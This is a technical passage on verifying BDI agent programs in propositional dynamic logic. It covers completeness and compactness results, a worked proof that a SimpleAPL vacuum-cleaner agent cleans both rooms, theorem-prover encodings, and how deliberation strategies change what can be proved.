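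Agent programs restrict the models in another way, because the arrows for *suck* have to match the description of *suck*. Let C be the set of action descriptions in a program. C determines the class of models, M_C, and the axioms, Ax_C. Alechina and colleagues' theorem is that for every C, Ax_C is sound and weakly complete for M_C, so there is a separate logic for each set of action descriptions. For example, the vacuum cleaner's program allows charging anywhere, so B room1 ∧ ¬B battery → ⟨charge⟩⊤ is derivable. If the programmer corrects the description so that *charge* requires room 2, and the robot cannot be in both rooms, then the same antecedent implies ¬⟨charge⟩⊤ instead. The theorem holds for both programs, so it does not establish which one describes the robot. In the paper on deliberation, the axioms also include the planning goal rules and the deliberation strategy, so each combination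 of program and strategy has its own logic.

### Weak and strong completeness

Weak completeness means that every valid formula is derivable. Strong completeness extends this to conclusions from a set of premises Γ, which may be infinite. If φ is true in every state where every formula in Γ is true, then φ is derivable from finitely many members of Γ.

PDL is only weakly complete. Let αⁿ stand for n repetitions of α, and take the set

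{[αⁿ]p : n ≥ 0} ∪ {⟨α*⟩¬p}.

Every finite subset of this set is satisfiable. If N is the largest exponent in the subset, take a chain of N + 2 states connected by α, with p false only in the last. Reaching ¬p from the first state takes N + 1 steps, so every formula in the subset is true there. But the whole set is unsatisfiable. If ⟨α*⟩¬p is true, then p is false after some finite number of steps k, which contradicts [αᵏ]p.

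The premises [αⁿ]p, one for each n, jointly imply [α*]p, but no finite subset of them does. A derivation can use only finitely many premises, so no sound system of ordinary derivations can be strongly complete for PDL. The example also shows that PDL is not compact, because in a compact logic a set of formulas is satisfiable whenever all its finite subsets are. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an alternative system with a rule that takes infinitely many premises, one for each n. It has the same theorems as the ordinary system.

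Restricting the models can make a logic that includes PDL compact, so including PDL does not by itself rule out strong completeness, although Alechina and colleagues give it as the reason they cannot prove strong completeness for their logic. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, in *Dynamic logic of propositional assignments*, study a logic in which each basic action makes one proposition true or false. All of PDL's valid formulas are also valid in this logic, but it is compact because every formula is equivalent to one without program expressions.

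SimpleAPL is similar. Each proposition is either in the belief base or not, and either way the agent could have only one unachieved goal about it. The vacuum cleaner's five propositions therefore allow at most 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of beliefs and goals. The combination determines what every action does, and therefore which formulas are true. If a set of formulas is unsatisfiable, we can pick a formula from the set that is false in each combination. That gives at most 1,024 formulas that cannot all be true together, so the logic is compact. *Behavioural Preorders on Stochastic Systems* (2019) notes that strong completeness follows directly from weak completeness in a compact logic. The difference between the two hardly matters for verification, because the starting situation and the property fit into a single formula.

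### How the completeness proof works

The proof begins with a consistent formula χ, meaning one whose negation is not derivable, and builds a model with a state in which χ is true. This is sufficient because, if φ is not derivable, then ¬φ is consistent, and a model of ¬φ is a counterexample to φ. Take

χ = ⟨(moveR; suck)*⟩B clean2,

which means that some number of rounds of moving right and vacuuming can leave room 2 clean.

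The first step is to collect the formulas that matter for the truth of χ. This collection is the Fischer-Ladner closure, after Fischer and Ladner (1979), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs*. It contains the subformulas of χ and breaks up the programs. A sequence ⟨ρ₁;ρ₂⟩ψ adds ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩ψ, a choice ⟨ρ₁ ∪ ρ₂⟩ψ adds ⟨ρ₁⟩ψ and ⟨ρ₂⟩ψ, and a loop ⟨ρ*⟩ψ adds ⟨ρ⟩⟨ρ*⟩ψ. For our example this gives

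χ, ⟨moveR; suck⟩χ, ⟨moveR⟩⟨suck⟩χ, ⟨suck⟩χ, B clean2.

Unrolling the loop leads back to χ, so the list is finite. Alechina and colleagues also add the beliefs in the actions' preconditions and postconditions, which here are *B room1*, *B room2*, *B battery* and *B clean1*. The closure consists of these nine formulas and their negations.

The states of the new model are the maximal consistent subsets of the closure. For each of the nine formulas, a state contains either the formula or its negation, without contradicting the axioms, so there are at most 2⁹ = 512 states. For example, no state contains both *B clean2* and ¬χ, because if room 2 is already clean, zero rounds are enough to get it clean.

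An α-arrow goes from state A to state B if Â ∧ ⟨α⟩B̂ is consistent, where Â is the conjunction of all formulas in A, and B̂ is the same for B. This means the axioms do not rule out α leading from a situation like A to one like B. The arrows for sequences, choices and loops are then built from those for single actions.

The central step is to prove the truth lemma, that a formula ψ from the closure is true in the state A exactly when A contains ψ. The proof is by induction on ψ, and loops are the hard case. Suppose A contains ⟨ρ*⟩ψ but no number of ρ-steps from A leads to a state that contains ψ. Let D be the set of states reachable from A by ρ-steps, including A itself, and let δ be the disjunction of their descriptions. No ρ-step leads out of D, so δ → [ρ]δ is derivable. By PDL's loop rule, so is δ → [ρ*]δ. Since every state in D contains ¬ψ, Â → [ρ*]¬ψ is derivable too, which contradicts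 the assumption that A is consistent.

This argument requires D to be finite, because otherwise δ would be infinitely long and so not a formula. The construction would fail if the states were maximal consistent sets of all formulas. The set {[αⁿ]p : n ≥ 0} ∪ {⟨α*⟩¬p} is consistent, since any derivation of a contradiction would use only a finite part of it. Some state would therefore contain the whole set, but no state can make all of its formulas true. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) describes the same obstacle in another non-compact logic.

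The proof so far is standard PDL. It remains to show that the new model belongs to M_C, meaning that its arrows match the action descriptions. If a state satisfies no precondition of α, the axioms yield Â → [α]⊥, so no α-arrow leaves it. If it satisfies one, the axioms guarantee that it has at least one α-successor and that every α-successor contains the matching postcondition. By the frame axiom, beliefs and goals about all other propositions stay the same.

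This last check has a gap, because it omits goals about the propositions that *do* occur in the postcondition. In M_C an action never creates a goal, and an agent that believes its battery is charged does not have the goal *battery*. The formula

B battery → [suck]¬G battery

is therefore valid. But the frame axiom says nothing about *battery* here, since *suck* changes it. Imagine a robot that acquires the goal *battery* whenever it vacuums. All the axioms, with the frame axiom corrected as above, are true of this robot, and the formula is false of it. So the formula is not derivable, and the axioms are incomplete. Two additions close the gap: an action creates no goals (¬Gp → [α]¬Gp), and it removes only goals that it achieves (Gp → [α](Gp ∨ Bp)), with matching versions for negative goals. Alechina and colleagues' guarantee that three plans clean both rooms needs neither.

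Errors like these are easy to make. Hoffman, a mathematician at Waterloo, examined a published proof system for ordinary *while* programs. An oversight had made the system unsound, and the corrected version turned out to be incomplete.

### Relative completeness

Hoffman's system was incomplete in a different sense, which logicians introduced for programs that compute with numbers. No sound proof system can derive every valid Hoare triple for such programs. The triple {true} a {false} is valid exactly when the program a never halts. If every valid triple had a derivation, a computer could list all derivations while running a. Eventually either a would halt or a derivation of {true} a {false} would appear. This procedure would solve the halting problem, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

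Statements about numbers are a second obstacle. The triple {true} skip {A}, where skip is a program that does nothing, is valid whenever A is a truth of arithmetic, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no proof system proves exactly those truths. Winskel, in *Completeness of the Hoare rules*, explains how to separate this limitation of the assertion language from any inadequacy in the program rules: assume all true assertions about the data as axioms, then ask whether the program rules suffice to prove every valid triple.

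Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, proved this for a language with conditionals, *while* loops and procedure calls. Completeness in Cook's sense also requires the assertion language to be expressive, a condition that *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) includes in its definition. Proving that ψ is true whenever a loop ends requires an invariant, and "if the loop halts from here, ψ will be true" always works. An expressive language has a formula for this condition for every loop and every ψ. Without such a formula, the proof may fail even though the rules are adequate.

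Edmund Clarke showed that some programming languages have no Hoare logic that is both sound and relatively complete. *A Sound and Complete Hoare Logic for Dynamically-Typed, Object-Oriented Programs* (2015) lists some of the language features his argument depends on, such as global variables and procedures that take other procedures as parameters.

SimpleAPL avoids this problem because it has finitely many propositions and no numbers, so a truth table can decide any question about its data. The Hoare system for the agent language GOAL is complete only in the relative sense.

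### From the models to the program's runs

Even with a sound and complete logic, someone can derive a false conclusion about a program if they translate the program incorrectly. Suppose someone translates the vacuum cleaner into PDL but omits r3, the rule for recharging. In the resulting expression every plan ends with *suck*, so "every completed run ends with a flat battery" is derivable. The derivation is correct and the formula is true in all the models, but the real program can finish a run with its battery charged.

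Even with the right rules, the match is not obvious, because the models contain an arrow for *suck* from every state that satisfies its precondition, whether or not the agent has a plan to vacuum. In the theorem-proving chapter, the models also have no plan base. The expression ξ(Λ) has to pick out the sequences of steps that the program can execute.

A correspondence theorem shows that it does. For the non-interleaved strategy, if a configuration c₀ has no plans and has the same beliefs and goals as a state s₀, then the agent can get from c₀ to a configuration c with an empty plan base by executing one or more plans exactly when a path that fits ξ(Λ) leads from s₀ to a state with the same beliefs and goals as c. Alechina and colleagues first prove this for a single plan, by induction on its structure, and then for any number of plans in succession.

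Every run of the program must have a counterpart in the models, and every path in the models must have a counterpart in the program. If a run were missing from the models, [ξ(Λ)]ψ could be provable even though that run violates ψ. An extra path in the models could make ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩ψ provable when the agent has no way to achieve ψ.

Interleaving makes the proof harder because a path in the model does not record which plan an action came from. If two plans both begin with α, a step labelled α could belong to either. The chapter resolves this by using the next action. If only the first plan contains that action, the ambiguous α belongs to the first plan. If the next action is α again, so that the path executes the opening α of both plans in a row, the two steps can be assigned to the plans in either order, since each α has the same effect on beliefs and goals.

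### From the semantics to the robot

The operational semantics is a mathematical description that a real interpreter may not follow. Even the two published semantics of SimpleAPL differ. When a plan's next action is impossible, the plan waits under the first semantics but is dropped under the second. A property with a correct proof under the first semantics may therefore not hold when the program runs on an interpreter that follows the second.

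The proofs also assume that the agent's beliefs match the physical world. If a sensor reports a full battery when the battery is flat, *B battery* is true but the robot cannot vacuum. No derivation in the logic can reveal this error, because the formulas are about the agent's belief base.

Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga (2022) draw the same boundary in *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs*, which presents a logic for programs that run statistical tests. A typical precondition is that the data are a sample from a normal distribution. Given that precondition, one can derive which conclusions the tests support. Whether the data came from such a distribution is an empirical question, which they discuss separately from the logic.

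Engineers can extend the proof to cover more of the system. They could prove that an interpreter implements the operational semantics, or add the environment to the models and describe how the sensors behave. Each extension replaces an assumption with a theorem, but the theorem has assumptions of its own, such as a correct compiler or an accurate description of the sensor.

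## How is an agent program proved correct in dynamic logic?

The SimpleAPL logic is small enough that one can prove by hand that the vacuum cleaner cleans both rooms. The method is to translate the whole program into one PDL expression and then work through it action by action, using axioms that come mostly from the action descriptions. Alechina and colleagues published the logic in 2007 and extended it, with Fahad Khan, in a chapter of *Specification and Verification of Multi-agent Systems* (edited by Dastani, Hindriks and Meyer, 2010).

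### Beliefs and goals as lookups

Logics that treat belief as a modal operator over possible worlds, as Rao and Georgeff's do, usually use the KD45 axioms. Under these axioms, an agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under implication. The agent is also fully aware of its beliefs, so if it doesn't believe p, it believes that it doesn't.

A SimpleAPL interpreter only looks words up in σ and γ, so Alechina and colleagues interpret B and G directly from these two sets. B can apply only to a single proposition, so the language has no formula for "the agent believes that it believes *clean1*" or "the agent believes that *clean1* implies *clean2*", and most of the KD45 axioms cannot be written in it. For an agent with a full classical reasoner, they would accept beliefs that are closed under classical consequence.

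Alechina and colleagues keep the operators B and G so that a single axiom scheme can express, for every proposition, that an agent never has a goal it believes it has achieved. Since *B clean1* and *G clean1* are simple lookups, one could replace them with two plain propositions, u₁ and u₂, and use ordinary PDL, but this would hide how the two are related.

### Translating the program

The translation follows the structure of the program text. In this summary, a prime marks the translation of a smaller piece:

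```
Belief tests   p                      becomes   B p
               -p                     becomes   ¬B p
Goal tests     p                      becomes   G p
               -p                     becomes   G -p
Plans          α                      becomes   α
               π1; π2                 becomes   π1′; π2′
               if β then π1 else π2   becomes   (β′?; π1′) ∪ (¬β′?; π2′)
               while β do π           becomes   (β′?; π′)*; ¬β′?
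```

A minus sign is translated differently for beliefs and goals. Because of the closed-world assumption, a negative belief becomes ¬B p. But an agent without the goal p doesn't necessarily want p to be false, so a negative goal has to be in the goal base explicitly and becomes G −p rather than ¬G p.

A planning goal rule κ <- β | π becomes (κ′ ∧ β′)?; π′, which tests whether the rule applies and then carries out its plan. If the rule has no goal part, the test covers only beliefs. An agent that finishes one plan before adopting another repeatedly chooses among its rules, so

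ξ(Λ) = ( ⋃ (κᵢ′ ∧ βᵢ′)?; πᵢ′ )⁺,

where the union covers all rules in Λ, and ρ⁺ abbreviates ρ; ρ*. For the vacuum cleaner, ξ(Λ) is vac⁺, with

```
vac =  (G clean1 ∧ B battery)?; ((B room1)?; suck   ∪  (¬B room1)?; moveL; suck)
    ∪  (G clean2 ∧ B battery)?; ((B room2)?; suck   ∪  (¬B room2)?; moveR; suck)
    ∪  (¬B battery)?;           ((B room2)?; charge ∪  (¬B room2)?; moveR; charge)
```

The formula printed in the chapter lacks the brackets around each pair of branches. Since the semicolon usually binds more tightly than the union sign, the printed formula would allow a robot outside room 1 to move left and vacuum without having the goal *clean1*. The chapter's input files for the theorem provers group the branches correctly.

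Here the deliberation strategy is part of the program expression. *Reasoning about agent execution strategies* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2008) puts it in the axioms instead. Each rule has a flag that is true while the rule's plan is under way. If the axioms let a rule apply only when no flag is true, the agent again completes one plan at a time.

### Matching paths to runs

By the correspondence theorem from the previous section, the paths that fit vac⁺ match the program's completed runs.

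The proof matches the interpreter's steps with the steps of a path in the model. In the run traced in the first section, the robot recharged in steps 4 to 7:

| Interpreter | Path in the model |
|---|---|
| adopt the plan of r3 | (¬B battery)? |
| test room2: false | (¬B room2)? |
| moveR | moveR |
| charge | charge |

The first two steps change only the plan base. In the model they are tests, which lead from a state back to itself. The last two steps change the agent's beliefs, using the same function Tⱼ in both the operational semantics and the model.

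To cover all plans, Alechina and colleagues prove a lemma about a plan π followed by a remainder π′. The agent can get from ⟨σ, γ, {π; π′}⟩ to ⟨σ′, γ′, {π′}⟩ exactly when a path that fits the translation of π leads from ⟨σ, γ⟩ to ⟨σ′, γ′⟩. They prove this by induction on the structure of π. Single actions and tests match as in the table. For an *if*, the interpreter and the path take the same branch because they evaluate the same condition on the same beliefs. A *while* loop that ends has run for finitely many iterations. Each iteration matches by the induction hypothesis, and the last test, where the condition is false, matches ¬β′?.

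The theorem then follows by induction on the number of plans in the run. The induction also shows that runs of exactly k plans match paths that fit vacᵏ, which is slightly stronger than the theorem. The proof that the robot cleans both rooms relies on this stronger result because it is about vac³, not vac⁺.

### The five axioms

The proof system consists of classical propositional logic, the axioms and rules of PDL, and five axiom schemes. In the table, prec and post are the translated precondition and postcondition of an action α, and ⊤ is a formula that is always true.

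| Axiom | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | B p → ¬G p | An agent that believes p does not have p as a goal. |
| A2 | G −p → B p | An agent that wants p to be false currently believes p. |
| A3 | precⱼ ∧ Φ → [α](postⱼ ∧ Φ) | If a precondition of α is true, the matching postcondition is true afterwards, and whatever Φ describes stays as it was. |
| A4 | ¬prec₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬precₖ → ¬⟨α⟩⊤ | If no precondition of α is true, α is impossible. |
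| A5 | precⱼ → ⟨α⟩⊤ | If some precondition of α is true, α is possible. |

A3 is the frame axiom. Its Φ must not contain any proposition from the postcondition or, with the correction from the previous section, any program expression. A1 and A2 are the same for every program, while A3 to A5 depend on the action descriptions. The planning goal rules don't appear in the axioms, so a programmer who rewrites a rule but keeps the actions can reuse the same axioms with a new ξ(Λ).

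A4 is easy to overlook because no successful run of the program seems to depend on it. The 2008 paper has an axiom that combines A3 and A5 but none corresponding to A4. In its models, as in those of the chapter, a robot with a flat battery cannot vacuum. But its axioms are also true of a robot that can vacuum with a flat battery, so one cannot derive ¬B battery → ¬⟨suck⟩⊤ from them, and the system as printed is incomplete.

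### Cleaning both rooms

The property to prove is

G clean1 ∧ G clean2 ∧ B battery ∧ B room1 → [vac³](B clean1 ∧ B clean2).

The proof also needs a fact about the building, ¬(B room1 ∧ B room2). Alechina and colleagues call such facts domain axioms. The descriptions of *suck* also depend on this axiom. Without it, the robot could be in both rooms, with a charged battery and room 2 dirty. A3 would then give [suck]B clean2 from the description for room 2, and [suck]¬B clean2 from the description for room 1, which doesn't mention *clean2*. Both can be true only if *suck* is impossible, but it is possible by A5.

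With the domain axiom, the antecedent implies the first of these descriptions. The others describe the robot after one or two plans, with X for the order that starts with room 1 and Y for the order that starts with room 2:

```
S   =   B room1 ∧ ¬B room2 ∧  B battery ∧ G clean1 ∧ G clean2

X1  =   B room1 ∧ ¬B room2 ∧ ¬B battery ∧ B clean1 ∧ G clean2
X2  =  ¬B room1 ∧  B room2 ∧  B battery ∧ B clean1 ∧ G clean2

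Y1  =  ¬B room1 ∧  B room2 ∧ ¬B battery ∧ G clean1 ∧ B clean2
Y2  =  ¬B room1 ∧  B room2 ∧  B battery ∧ G clean1 ∧ B clean2
```

It is enough to derive five formulas:

```
(1)  S  → [vac](X1 ∨ Y1)
(2)  X1 → [vac]X2
(3)  Y1 → [vac]Y2
(4)  X2 → [vac](B clean1 ∧ B clean2)
(5)  Y2 → [vac](B clean1 ∧ B clean2)
```

Three PDL axioms take *vac* apart. [ρ ∪ τ]ψ is equivalent to [ρ]ψ ∧ [τ]ψ, so each rule can be handled separately. [ρ; τ]ψ is equivalent to [ρ][τ]ψ. And [φ?]ψ is equivalent to φ → ψ, so a rule or branch whose test is false adds nothing to prove. For r1 and the result X1, for example, the three axioms turn the box formula into

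(G clean1 ∧ B battery) → ((B room1 → [suck]X1) ∧ (¬B room1 → [moveL][suck]X1)).

In S, B room1 is true, so the part about moveL is vacuous, and only S → [suck]X1 is left to prove. This is an instance of A3 with precondition B room1 ∧ B battery, postcondition B clean1 ∧ ¬B battery, and Φ equal to B room1 ∧ ¬B room2 ∧ G clean2.

**The first plan.** In S the battery is charged, so the test of r3 is false. Under r1 the robot vacuums where it is, which leads to X1. Under r2 the robot takes the *else* branch because it is not in room 2. It moves right and vacuums, which leads to Y1, and (1) follows.

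The second plan starts in X1 or Y1, where the battery is flat, so only r3 applies. From X1 the robot must move right before charging, and it ends in X2. In Y1 it is already in room 2, so it charges there and ends in Y2. This gives (2) and (3).

Before the third plan, the battery is charged again, so r3 does not apply. In X2 the robot believes that room 1 is clean, so by A1 it no longer has the goal *clean1*. This excludes r1, so the robot follows r2 and vacuums room 2. Without A1, the robot could still have the goal *clean1* in X2. It might then go back and vacuum room 1 a second time, leaving room 2 dirty after three plans. In Y2, A1 excludes r2 in the same way, so the robot follows r1, moves left and vacuums room 1. This gives (4) and (5).

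Each action in the proof needs one instance of A3:

| Order | Plan | Action | Precondition | Postcondition | Φ, which stays true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| room 1 first | 1 | suck | room1, battery | clean1, -battery | B room1 ∧ ¬B room2 ∧ G clean2 |
| | 2 | moveR | room1 | -room1, room2 | ¬B battery ∧ B clean1 ∧ G clean2 |
| | 2 | charge | -battery | battery | ¬B room1 ∧ B room2 ∧ B clean1 ∧ G clean2 |
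| | 3 | suck | room2, battery | clean2, -battery | B clean1 |
| room 2 first | 1 | moveR | room1 | -room1, room2 | B battery ∧ G clean1 ∧ G clean2 |
| | 1 | suck | room2, battery | clean2, -battery | ¬B room1 ∧ B room2 ∧ G clean1 |
| | 2 | charge | -battery | battery | ¬B room1 ∧ B room2 ∧ G clean1 ∧ B clean2 |
| | 3 | moveL | room2 | -room2, room1 | B battery ∧ B clean2 |
| | 3 | suck | room1, battery | clean1, -battery | B clean2 |

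To join the rounds, use the PDL rule that derives [vac]A → [vac]B from A → B. From (2) and (3) it follows that X1 ∨ Y1 → [vac](X2 ∨ Y2), and from (4) and (5) that X2 ∨ Y2 → [vac](B clean1 ∧ B clean2). Together with (1) this gives

S → [vac][vac][vac](B clean1 ∧ B clean2),

which is S → [vac³](B clean1 ∧ B clean2).

### Proving that the plans finish

So far the proof covers only runs that complete three plans, and it would still be valid if no such runs existed. S → [vac⁵]ψ, for instance, is derivable for every ψ because the robot stops after four plans, so no run completes five.

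A5 rules this out for three plans. In every row of the table, the action's precondition is true when the action is due, so by A5 the action is possible. In PDL, ⟨α⟩ψ follows from ⟨α⟩⊤ and [α]ψ. Applying this to each action in turn shows that every plan the robot can adopt in the first three rounds has a complete run. Since SimpleAPL plans are deterministic, each of these plans finishes. At least one rule also applies in each of S, X1, Y1, X2 and Y2. An agent that follows the non-interleaved strategy and keeps taking steps while it can will therefore complete three plans and leave both rooms clean.

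The corresponding diamond formula, S → ⟨vac³⟩(B clean1 ∧ B clean2), takes much less to prove, since one order of cleaning is enough. It follows from the four rows for "room 1 first", the matching instances of A5, and PDL.

### The theorem provers

Alechina and colleagues also gave their properties to two automated theorem provers. MSPASS handles PDL formulas without the repetition operator *, and PDL-TABLEAU handles repetition as well. They report that they can prove both the diamond and the box formula for vac³ with such a prover, and they print the MSPASS input for the diamond. They describe verification through the prover's web interface as "virtually instantaneous".

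The input contains eight axioms, four from A3 and four from A5. The four from A3 describe the same actions as the "room 1 first" rows above, so the machine proof covers only that order. The proof also doesn't need the domain axiom. If the robot believed after the first plan that it was in room 2 as well as room 1, it would charge without moving first, but it would still end up in room 2 with a charged battery.

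The file's description field states that the agent "will achieve its goals", but proving a diamond formula shows only that it can. The prover does not check such descriptions, so anyone relying on a machine proof has to read the formula itself.

### The commitment property

A further property concerns how the agent treats its goals:

G clean1 → [vac⁺](B clean1 ∨ G clean1).

If the agent has the goal of cleaning room 1, at the end of every completed run it either believes the room is clean or still has the goal. Alechina and colleagues call this a version of blind commitment, a term from Rao and Georgeff's logics.

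Since vac⁺ allows any number of plans, the proof can't go through them one by one, as the cleaning proof does. It uses the invariant I = *B clean1* ∨ *G clean1* instead. Moving, charging and vacuuming room 2 don't affect *clean1*, so by A3 they preserve I when their preconditions are true. Vacuuming room 1 makes *B clean1* true, and therefore I. If no precondition of an action is true, the action is impossible by A4, so I is vacuously true after it. Unlike the cleaning proof, this one needs A4, because I alone doesn't determine where the robot is or whether its battery is charged.

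Therefore every action preserves I. Tests change nothing, so I → [vac]I is derivable. PDL's loop rule then gives I → [vac*]I. The commitment property follows because G clean1 implies I and every run of vac⁺ is also a run of vac*.

Alechina and colleagues split the machine proof at the same point. They proved I → [vac]I with MSPASS, which is possible because the formula contains no repetition, and proved the rest with PDL-TABLEAU. They describe the first result as a lemma for the second, but the printed PDL-TABLEAU input omits it and repeats facts about the actions.

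The property is more specific to cleaning than its name suggests. Take the robot from the first section that starts with a flat battery and the goal *battery*. After it has recharged and cleaned a room, it neither believes that the battery is charged nor has the goal of charging it, so

G battery → [vac⁺](B battery ∨ G battery)

is false, even though the robot kept its goal until it had achieved it. The formula for *clean1* is true only because no action makes a clean room dirty. To express "keeps the goal until it believes it achieved" for any proposition, one has to look at single actions: Gp → [α](Gp ∨ Bp). This is one of the two formulas that the previous section added to close the gap in the completeness proof.

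### Encodings written by hand

Alechina and colleagues wrote all the prover inputs by hand, and the inputs do not quite match the program. In both files for the commitment property, *charge* is impossible outside room 2, but the program's action descriptions let the robot charge anywhere. Strictly speaking, then, the proof is about a different robot, though the difference does not matter here because charging never changes *clean1*.

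The PDL-TABLEAU file also contains a mistake. One of its axioms is

B clean1 ∧ B room2 ∧ B battery → [suck](G clean1 ∧ B clean2 ∧ B room2 ∧ ¬B battery).

According to this, after vacuuming room 2, a robot that has already cleaned room 1 has the goal of cleaning it again. By A3, the formula after [suck] should contain *B clean1* instead of *G clean1*. The commitment property still holds, because it only requires *B clean1* or *G clean1* to be true.

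With the full set of axioms, the mistake would make the starting state S contradictory, and a prover could then derive any claim about it, including that the robot never cleans anything. In X2, the faulty axiom gives [suck]G clean1 and A3 gives [suck]B clean1. By A1, G clean1 and B clean1 cannot both be true after *suck*, so *suck* would have to be impossible, but by A5 it is possible. X2 would therefore be contradictory, and so would S, because the other axioms show that the robot can reach X2 from S.

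A program could generate the axioms from the action descriptions, which would avoid such slips, but Alechina and colleagues warn that a straightforward method produces far more frame axioms than a person would write. Jensen (2021), in *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, cites their work as a successful use of theorem proving on agents, and uses Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose proof assistant, for agents written in GOAL. In such a proof assistant, one can define the semantics of the agent language once and derive the facts about each action from that definition. If a fact is mistyped, its proof fails, so the error does not become an axiom.

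## How does the deliberation strategy change what can be proved?

The proof that the vacuum cleaner cleans both rooms covers only an agent that finishes each plan before adopting another, because all runs of vac⁺ are of this kind. For an agent that interleaves its plans, Alechina and colleagues give a second translation in the theorem-proving chapter, with its own correspondence theorem. In their paper on deliberation (presented in 2008, published in full in 2010), they use the same translation for every strategy and express the strategy in the axioms, so a developer who changes the interpreter replaces a few axioms and keeps the translated program.

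### Breakfast and work

Their example is an agent that believes it is at home and that it is raining, and has the goals *breakfast* and *work*. It has four actions, each of which it can execute only at home:

| Action | Change in beliefs |
|---|---|
| *eat_breakfast* | adds *breakfast* |
| *take_umbrella* | adds *umbrella* |
| *take_sunglasses* | adds *sunglasses* |
| *walk_work* | adds *work* and removes *home* |

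Two planning goal rules tell it when to use them:

| Rule | Goal | Belief | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | *work* | *home* | an *if* that tests *raining* and chooses between *take_umbrella* and *take_sunglasses*, followed in either case by *walk_work* |
| r2 | *breakfast* | *home* | *eat_breakfast* |

No action brings the agent back home, so it has to eat before it leaves. However, both rules apply at the start, and the program does not specify which comes first.

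Alechina and colleagues consider four strategies:

```
(i)   fully interleaved
      repeat:  apply a rule, or execute one step of any plan

(ni)  non-interleaved
      repeat:  apply a rule, then execute its plan to the end

(as)  alternating, single action
      repeat:  apply a rule, then execute one step of one plan

(am)  alternating, multi-action
      repeat:  apply a rule, then execute one step of every plan
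```

Under the last three, the agent has to apply a rule at the start of each cycle if one is applicable, and otherwise goes straight on to its plans. Evaluating the condition of an *if* counts as a step. Here is one run under each strategy:

| Strategy | Run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | r1, r2, eat_breakfast, rain?, take_umbrella, walk_work | both goals |
| (ni) | r1, rain?, take_umbrella, walk_work | work only |
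| (as) | r1, rain?, r2, take_umbrella, (no rule), walk_work, (no rule), eat_breakfast fails | work only |
| (am) | r1, rain?, r2, take_umbrella, eat_breakfast, (no rule), walk_work | both goals |

The agent can also achieve both goals under (ni) and (as), by choosing r2 first, and it can miss breakfast under (i).

These strategies resemble those of real platforms. According to Leask and Logan, in *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL*, 3APL uses (am), and the agent language Jason by default uses a version of (as) in which the plans take strict turns. They say the main advantage of (ni) is that it avoids conflicts between plans, but the agent cannot respond to a new goal until it has finished its current plan. Under (as) and (am), the agent can deal with an urgent task in the middle of a long one, but its plans may interfere with each other.

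The vacuum cleaner's overlapping plans in the first section are an example, and (am) does not prevent them. If the robot adopts r2's plan first and r1's in the next cycle, it can still end up in room 2 with only *suck* left in both plans and enough charge to execute only one.

### One translation for all strategies

The translation gives each rule rᵢ a block of three parts. The action δᵢ applies the rule, the translated plan follows, and a bookkeeping action eᵢ marks the plan's end. For the breakfast program the blocks are

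```
B1 = δ1; ((t1(raining); take_umbrella1) ∪ (t1(¬raining); take_sunglasses1));
         walk_work1; e1
B2 = δ2; eat_breakfast2; e2
```

and the whole program becomes

ξ(Λ) = B1⁺ ∪ B2⁺ ∪ (B1⁺ ∥ B2⁺).

The operator ∥ means interleaving, so ρ ∥ τ allows every way of merging a run of ρ with a run of τ that keeps the order within each. With more rules, ξ(Λ) is the union over all non-empty sets of rules, with the blocks of each set interleaved. The agent may therefore use any of its rules, any number of times, in any mixture. This expression corresponds to the fully interleaved strategy. The axioms for the other strategies remove the runs those strategies forbid.

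Interleaving requires a change to the semantics of PDL. Suppose *take_umbrella* leads from state s₀ to s₁, *eat_breakfast* from s₁ to s₂, and *walk_work* from s₂ to s₃. The work plan's part of this run consists of the steps (s₀, s₁) and (s₂, s₃), with a jump in between. In ordinary PDL, a sequence cannot contain such a jump. Alechina and colleagues allow jumps when building runs, but evaluate formulas only on complete paths without jumps.

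Every action is now labelled with the number of its plan, so the correspondence proof no longer has to establish which of two plans an action came from. Tests also become numbered actions, tᵢ(φ), because some strategies require a test to change the state.

What it changes is a set of flags, which join the agent's beliefs and goals in each state of the model. Each plan has three:

- *startᵢ* is true while the plan is under way. Applying the rule sets it, and eᵢ clears it.
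- *failᵢ* becomes true when the plan reaches an action that is impossible.
- *stepᵢ* records that the plan has taken a step in the current cycle. Only (as) and (am) use it.

The fail flag is needed because a path through ξ(Λ) has to go through the whole text of a plan, while the interpreter drops a plan at its first impossible action. For example, suppose the robot is already in room 2 when it tries to execute *moveR; charge*. In the operational semantics, the interpreter drops the plan and the battery stays flat. In the model, *moveR* only sets the fail flag. While that flag is true, every action of the plan leaves the state unchanged, so the path passes through *charge* without charging the battery. The bookkeeping action then clears the flags.

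### From interleaved to non-interleaved

The axioms for strategies (i) and (ni) differ only in when a rule can fire. Φ is any formula that does not contain *startᵢ*, and ⟨[δᵢ]⟩ again combines the box and the diamond.

| | Fully interleaved (i) | Non-interleaved (ni) |
|---|---|---|
| When rᵢ can fire, and what changes | ¬startᵢ ∧ κᵢ′ ∧ βᵢ′ ∧ Φ → ⟨[δᵢ]⟩(startᵢ ∧ Φ) | ¬start₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬startₙ ∧ κᵢ′ ∧ βᵢ′ ∧ Φ → ⟨[δᵢ]⟩(startᵢ ∧ Φ) |
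| When rᵢ cannot fire | startᵢ ∨ ¬(κᵢ′ ∧ βᵢ′) → [δᵢ]⊥ | start₁ ∨ … ∨ startₙ ∨ ¬(κᵢ′ ∧ βᵢ′) → [δᵢ]⊥ |

Under (i), a rule has to wait only for its own earlier plan to finish, while under (ni) it has to wait for every plan. After the agent applies r1, *start₁* is true. Under the bottom-left axiom, this does not block r2, because r2's own flag is still false. The bottom-right axiom blocks r2 until e₁ clears *start₁*. By then the agent has walked to work, so the belief condition of r2 is false and the agent cannot have breakfast.

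With the (ni) axioms, ξ(Λ) still contains ∥, but no path can mix two plans. The expression then has the same runs as a repeated choice among complete blocks, as Alechina and colleagues observe in their 2008 short paper, which covers only these two strategies. That is the form of vac⁺, so the older translation follows from the axioms.

### Taking turns

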